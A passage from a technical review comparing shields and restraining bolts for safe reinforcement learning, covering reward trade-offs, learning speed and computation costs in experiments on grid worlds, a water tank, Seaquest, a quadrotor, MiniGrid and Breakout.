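A threshold still trades safety against reward, but the designer makes that trade once, by deciding how much risk is acceptable, usually with some idea of how much a stricter limit would hurt performance on the task. Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield temporarily when the agent stops making progress. This can get the agent moving again, but it allows the agent to take more risk when it performs poorly.

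Penalizing a violation rather than forbidding it is reasonable if the loss it causes can be measured and compensated, and if whoever benefits from the risk also bears the loss. The three-second rule for the tank's valve is a good example because it exists only to limit wear. If switching early saves more in energy than it costs in repairs, breaking the rule is the right decision, and a shield would prevent it.

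The case is different if the agent might injure someone. A delivery company gains from a faster route, but a pedestrian bears the risk and has not agreed to it. With a penalty, the agent would accept more risk to the pedestrian when the parcel was more valuable. A limit on risk that is set independently of the reward prevents this. It also avoids the problem with giving safety absolute priority, which kept the self-driving car in the earlier example from ever leaving its garage.

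The designer still has to justify the limit, including the period it covers. Jansen and colleagues give 0.5% as a sensible limit on the probability that an autonomous taxi collides with another car. If this limit applied to each trip, a taxi operating at that limit and making 20 trips a day would have a collision about every ten days.

A designer can also combine the two methods by having the shield penalize risky actions that it still allows. The shield then blocks risks that no reward could justify, and the penalties discourage the agent from taking the remaining risks for very little gain.

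## What does each approach cost in task performance?

A safe agent can earn less than the best possible reward because the rule forbids high-reward behaviour, because the shield is more cautious than the rule requires, or because the agent hasn't learned the best policy still open to it. An experiment that reports only the final reward can't separate these causes. Making an agent safe also takes extra computation, which the reward doesn't measure.

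### Separating the costs

The first three costs can be written as differences between returns. All returns below count only the ordinary reward, not penalties or a bolt's extra reward.

```
J_free     best return if there were no rule
J_rule     best return of any policy that never breaks the rule
J_shield   best return of any policy that the shield allows
J_agent    return of the trained agent

J_free − J_agent  =  (J_free − J_rule)       cost of the rule
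                   + (J_rule − J_shield)     cost of caution
                   + (J_shield − J_agent)    cost of imperfect learning
```

Suppose the best policy for the hot water tank earns 100 units an hour without the rule and 94 with it. The designer overestimates the inflow, as in the earlier example, which makes the shield overcautious and lowers the best possible return to 90. After training, the agent earns 87. The rule therefore reduces the return by 6 units, the shield's excess caution by 4, and imperfect learning by 3. A better model could recover the 4 units lost to caution, and more training could recover the 3 lost to imperfect learning, but recovering the other 6 would require a different rule.

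An absolute shield loses no task performance to excess caution if its abstraction allows exactly the behavior possible in the real environment, because it then blocks only actions that could actually make a violation unavoidable.

With a restraining bolt, the policy that maximizes the combined reward can have a lower ordinary return than J_rule, for example if the bolt rewards the agent for stalling. Its ordinary return can also be higher, because the agent may break the rule when doing so increases the combined reward. If the tank's agent earned 98 units by switching the valve early, its return would be higher than that of any agent that keeps the rule. A comparison of rewards is therefore misleading unless it also includes violations.

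### How blocking changes the speed of learning

Unsafe actions often end an episode, so an untrained agent can spend much of its training on short, failed attempts. Suppose one of the four actions in every state is fatal and the goal is at least 10 steps away. An agent that acts at random has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of surviving 10 steps and a 0.3% chance of surviving 20. A shield blocks the fatal action, so the agent always survives and has many more chances to find the goal.

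Könighofer and colleagues found that shielded episodes in the game *Snake* lasted longer, especially early in training, so they compared agents by training steps (270,000 in all) rather than by games. The shielded agents still earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. Comparing by games would have favoured the shielded agents even more, because each of their games contained more experience.

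A post-posed shield can also speed up learning by letting the agent update several values in one step.

But blocking can also slow learning. The agent gains no experience from actions it never takes, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that unrestricted agents sometimes learn more about the environment because they explore unsafe actions. A shield may also block the shortest route to the goal, and an agent that explores at random takes longer to find a detour. When a shield replaces the agent's actions, the agent may have trouble learning which of its choices led to the reward.

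The agent also has more to learn when it must keep track of the rule's state. Without the three-second rule, the tank's agent has to distinguish 198 states, given 99 water levels and two valve positions. With the rule there are 594, so an agent that stores its values in a table has three times as many to learn. A restraining bolt for the same rule has the same effect, because its agent needs the same automaton state.

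### The first shielding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five small tasks, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Reward compared with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | Q-learning | 2 s | Same maximum, reached sooner |
| 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or the opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 s | Higher for the best shielded agent |
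| Car | No crashes into walls | Deep Q-learning | 2 s | Rose faster |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | Deep Q-learning | Not reported | About the same |
| Water tank | Level limits and three-second rule | Q-learning and Sarsa | Under 1 s | Same optimum, reached sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order while avoiding walls and not lingering on any of four bombs. It earned its reward only after completing the sequence. In the 15×9 grid, it had to visit two regions while an opponent circled the centre. The car chose among eight headings and earned reward for each step clockwise around a block. After a crash, it received a penalty and had to start again, so avoiding crashes also gave it more time to practise.

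In the tank experiment, energy consumption depended on the state in a way that created several local optima where an agent could get stuck. Agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much faster.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones on every task. The tasks made this result likely. Both grid-world shields used exact models of their environments, so they didn't have to block safe actions as a precaution. The *Seaquest* shield read the simulator's state, so it didn't have to allow for sensor error. The car's shield used a coarser model and may have kept the car farther from the walls than necessary, but the car was rewarded for its direction of travel, so driving closer to the walls would have gained it little.

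The rules themselves also reduce task performance only slightly. A car that crashes stops earning reward, and a submarine has to surface for oxygen for the game to continue. On tasks like these, the best policy without a rule already avoids most of what the rule forbids.

The faster learning in the grid worlds could come from avoiding unsafe actions, from extra value updates, or both. An agent that submitted a single action updated at least two values whenever the shield rejected that action, and an agent that submitted a list of three could update up to four. The experiments don't separate the two effects. Alshiekh and colleagues also don't report how many times they ran each experiment, so it is unclear how much the results varied.

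### Large penalties without a shield

In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions did not reach the maximum reward, whereas the shielded agent and an unshielded agent without the large penalties both did. The shield also sped up learning, while the large penalties did not.

This agent resembles one with a restraining bolt, because every action stayed available and only the reward discouraged violations. It is closest to the later, normative bolts, which penalize violations but don't reward compliance. An agent with a bolt would also have seen the automaton's state, though, and Alshiekh and colleagues don't say whether this agent could. That doesn't matter for the rule against crashes, which doesn't depend on earlier steps, but it does for the rule about bombs, which lets a robot spend two steps on a bomb before it must leave. If the robot can't tell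 how many steps it has spent there, a large penalty for staying a third step may also teach it to avoid a harmless second one.

The shortfall may also come partly from how the researchers measured reward. Their curves show the accumulated reward per episode and apparently include the penalties, since they note that only unshielded agents had negative rewards. Suppose an exploring robot crashes once in every 20 episodes. A penalty of 10 lowers its average reward by 0.5, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers it by 50, even if its policy is the same. The lower rewards could therefore mean that large penalties made the agent too timid, or they could reflect only larger deductions for the same mistakes.

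This experiment suggests that large penalties can hurt performance, but it doesn't measure how a well-designed bolt would perform. A bolt's designer would choose the penalty to fit the task, and Alshiekh and colleagues report no search for a better one.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection with unrestricted agents on two balancing tasks, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each combination. All three safe methods used the same set of safe states, so none had a better model than the others. The agents trained for 60,000 steps on an inverted pendulum and 200,000 on a simulated quadrotor, which flew in a vertical plane and had to hover at a target despite random disturbances.

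On the pendulum, making the agents safe barely reduced their reward. With the algorithm TD3, for example, masked and unrestricted agents both averaged a reward of −0.07, where 0 is the best possible. The differences were larger on the quadrotor. The table gives average rewards over 30 test episodes after training, for the three algorithms with complete and legible results. Values closer to 0 are better.

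| Algorithm | Unrestricted | Masking | Random safe replacement | The same, with penalties | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

With discrete actions, the unrestricted PPO agent learned to hover and committed no violations in the test. The best safe method matched its reward, while masking and projection earned less. With continuous actions, the unrestricted agents had violation rates of 94% and 95% and earned far less than any safe agent. A quadrotor that drifts out of the safe region probably can't recover, so it loses both safety and reward for the rest of the episode.

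These failures are hard to reconcile with Krasowski and colleagues' description of TD3 as the unrestricted algorithm that converged fastest in training, so the size of the advantage in the last two rows is doubtful. The training curves support the more modest conclusion that safe agents started with higher rewards and converged about as fast as unrestricted agents, or faster.

A correct shield can still hinder the agent, as projection shows. Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves the agent with few safe actions at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, it may have almost none. With SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, projection changed about half of the agent's actions, while random replacement changed only about 5% and earned more reward (−0.15 compared with about −0.20). Krasowski and colleagues found that agents that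 needed fewer corrections tended to earn more.

Following the rule doesn't reduce performance much in either task, since an agent that balances well is also safe. Krasowski and colleagues point out that performance and safety often conflict in other tasks. A car that drives faster arrives earlier but has more trouble avoiding collisions, and a car with an overly cautious shield might stay at the side of the road forever.

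### Risk thresholds in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer published a comparison in 2026 using their extension of MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. They trained the shielded agents with masked PPO and the others with ordinary PPO, averaging five runs for each setting. They plot the returns and violations as curves without giving exact values.

In the first environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles near lava, where it had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. One shield allowed actions with a risk of at most 1%, and the other allowed at most 0.1%. This threshold determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training, with few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout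 training.

The unshielded agent here is closer to a bolt than it might seem. "Never touch the lava" needs no memory, so a restraining bolt's automaton would have nothing useful to tell the agent. Its penalty of 1 works just like a bolt that charges 1 for a violation. The penalty was probably too small to make the agent as careful as the shields did. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, a risky route takes 10 steps and a safe one takes 20. If slipping into lava ends the episode and the discount on the penalty is ignored, the risky route is worth more as long as

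```
(1 − p) · 0.99¹⁰ − p  >  0.99²⁰,     that is,   p < 4.5%
```

where p is the probability of slipping into the lava. An agent that learned perfectly would accept a 4% risk to save ten steps, while either shield would stop it. A larger penalty would change this, but Pranger and Könighofer tested only one.

In the second environment, an adversary patrolled the grid. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught and 0.01 for every step. The shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and it kept getting caught.

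This shield was more conservative than necessary. Its model let the adversary move in whatever way was worst for the agent, but the adversary actually followed a fixed route. The agent still learned the task, so the extra restrictions can't have severely harmed its performance. Measuring their effect would require training another agent with a shield whose model includes the route.

### Training times with restraining bolts

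De Giacomo and colleagues instead measured whether an agent with a bolt could learn to satisfy a temporal rule within a reasonable time. They used *Breakout*, the cocktail party and Sapientino, an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5×7 grid. The grid has three cells of each of seven colours, and the robot beeps to mark a visit.

| Task | Agent | Rule | Training time | Best policy |
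|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, 4×6 bricks | Moves and shoots | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | Satisfied the rule |
| *Breakout*, 4×5 bricks | Only moves | The same | 1 hour | Satisfied the rule |
| Sapientino | Moves in four directions | Visit two cells of each colour, in order | 3 minutes | Score of 14 |
| Sapientino | Drives and turns | Visit all three cells of each colour, in order | 1 hour | Score of 21 |
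| Cocktail party | Serves two guests | One drink and one snack each; no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | Score of 4 |

The scores match complete success, with 14 or 21 cells visited and four items served. All the agents learned with a version of Sarsa in unoptimised, single-threaded Python, so faster software could shorten these times considerably.

The training times don't show how much a harder rule slows learning, because the researchers changed the robot along with the rule in Sapientino, and the agent along with the number of bricks in *Breakout*. The scores come from the best policy found within time limits chosen to guarantee success. That policy was tested without exploration, so the scores leave out violations during training.

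The experiments also don't show how much the bolt reduced ordinary reward. In Sapientino, the bolt supplies the whole task, so without it the robot would only learn to move around the grid. In *Breakout*, an agent can learn to clear all the bricks without a bolt, so the left-to-right rule restricts an existing task. But De Giacomo and colleagues give no training times or rewards for the same agent without the bolt, and they include no shielded agent.

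A shield for the *Breakout* rule would probably behave differently. It would need a model of the ball's flight and would have to stop the agent from completing a column too early. If every bounce risked hitting the wrong brick, the only safe choice might be to miss the ball, which would satisfy the rule but ruin the game. A bolt avoids this problem because its agent can accept a small risk of clearing the columns in the wrong order.

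### Computation before and during the run

Computing the small shields above takes negligible time compared with training a neural network. Larger environments are harder. Pranger and Könighofer's program has to list every state of the model explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces.

Some methods build the shield gradually while the agent learns, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). Its agents needed about as many training episodes as agents without a shield, but building the shields increased running time.

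At runtime, a shield for a small discrete environment only has to look up the allowed actions in a table. With continuous states, a complete table is often impossible, so the shield has to check actions while the agent is running. According to Krasowski and colleagues, masking a discrete set of actions takes time proportional to their number. Replacing unsafe actions using a fail-safe controller requires only one safe action, so the time it takes need not grow with the number of actions. Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step, and small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution.

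Finding the safe states is often the larger problem. One standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical with more than four state variables, and even the simplified quadrotor has six. Krasowski and colleagues used a method that scales better, but they still had to convert its result into a list of inequalities, and this conversion requires too much computation for larger systems.

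A bolt takes little computation to run, because the computation at each step doesn't depend on how many actions the agent has. Before training, it requires the automata but doesn't require solving a game. Choosing rewards that are large enough is the computationally demanding part. Searching for them may require many training runs, and Neufeld and colleagues' exact calculation took hours even for a small game.

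### Comparing a shield and a bolt on the same task

A limited search found no experiment that trains both a shielded agent and an agent with an automaton-based reward on the same task. In the cocktail party task, the mask performed better than a restraining bolt, but it also blocked useless attempts to serve, which made the task easier.

Brorholt and colleagues come close in another way, with the comparison of shields and penalties described earlier. Following the rule did reduce task performance there, unlike in most of the grid worlds, since the agents with the lowest costs were among those that broke it. However, the penalties applied to safety violations in general, and there is no sign that an automaton tracked a temporal rule for the agent.

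In several small simulated tasks, shielded agents have learned at least as fast as unshielded ones, and often faster. There is much less evidence on final performance. The results don't support a general estimate of how much reward an agent gains or loses with a shield instead of a restraining bolt, because most of the unshielded agents had untuned penalties and many of the shields had unusually good models.

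A fair test would use a task where breaking the rule increases the ordinary reward, such as the tank with a large energy saving for switching the valve early. Both agents would see the automaton's state and make the same number of updates per step. The researchers would tune the bolt's reward, build the shield from a model with realistic errors, and report ordinary reward and violations separately over many runs. They would also count the time spent on tuning and modelling, since tuning a bolt's penalties over a hundred training runs may take longer than the week an engineer spends modelling a shield.
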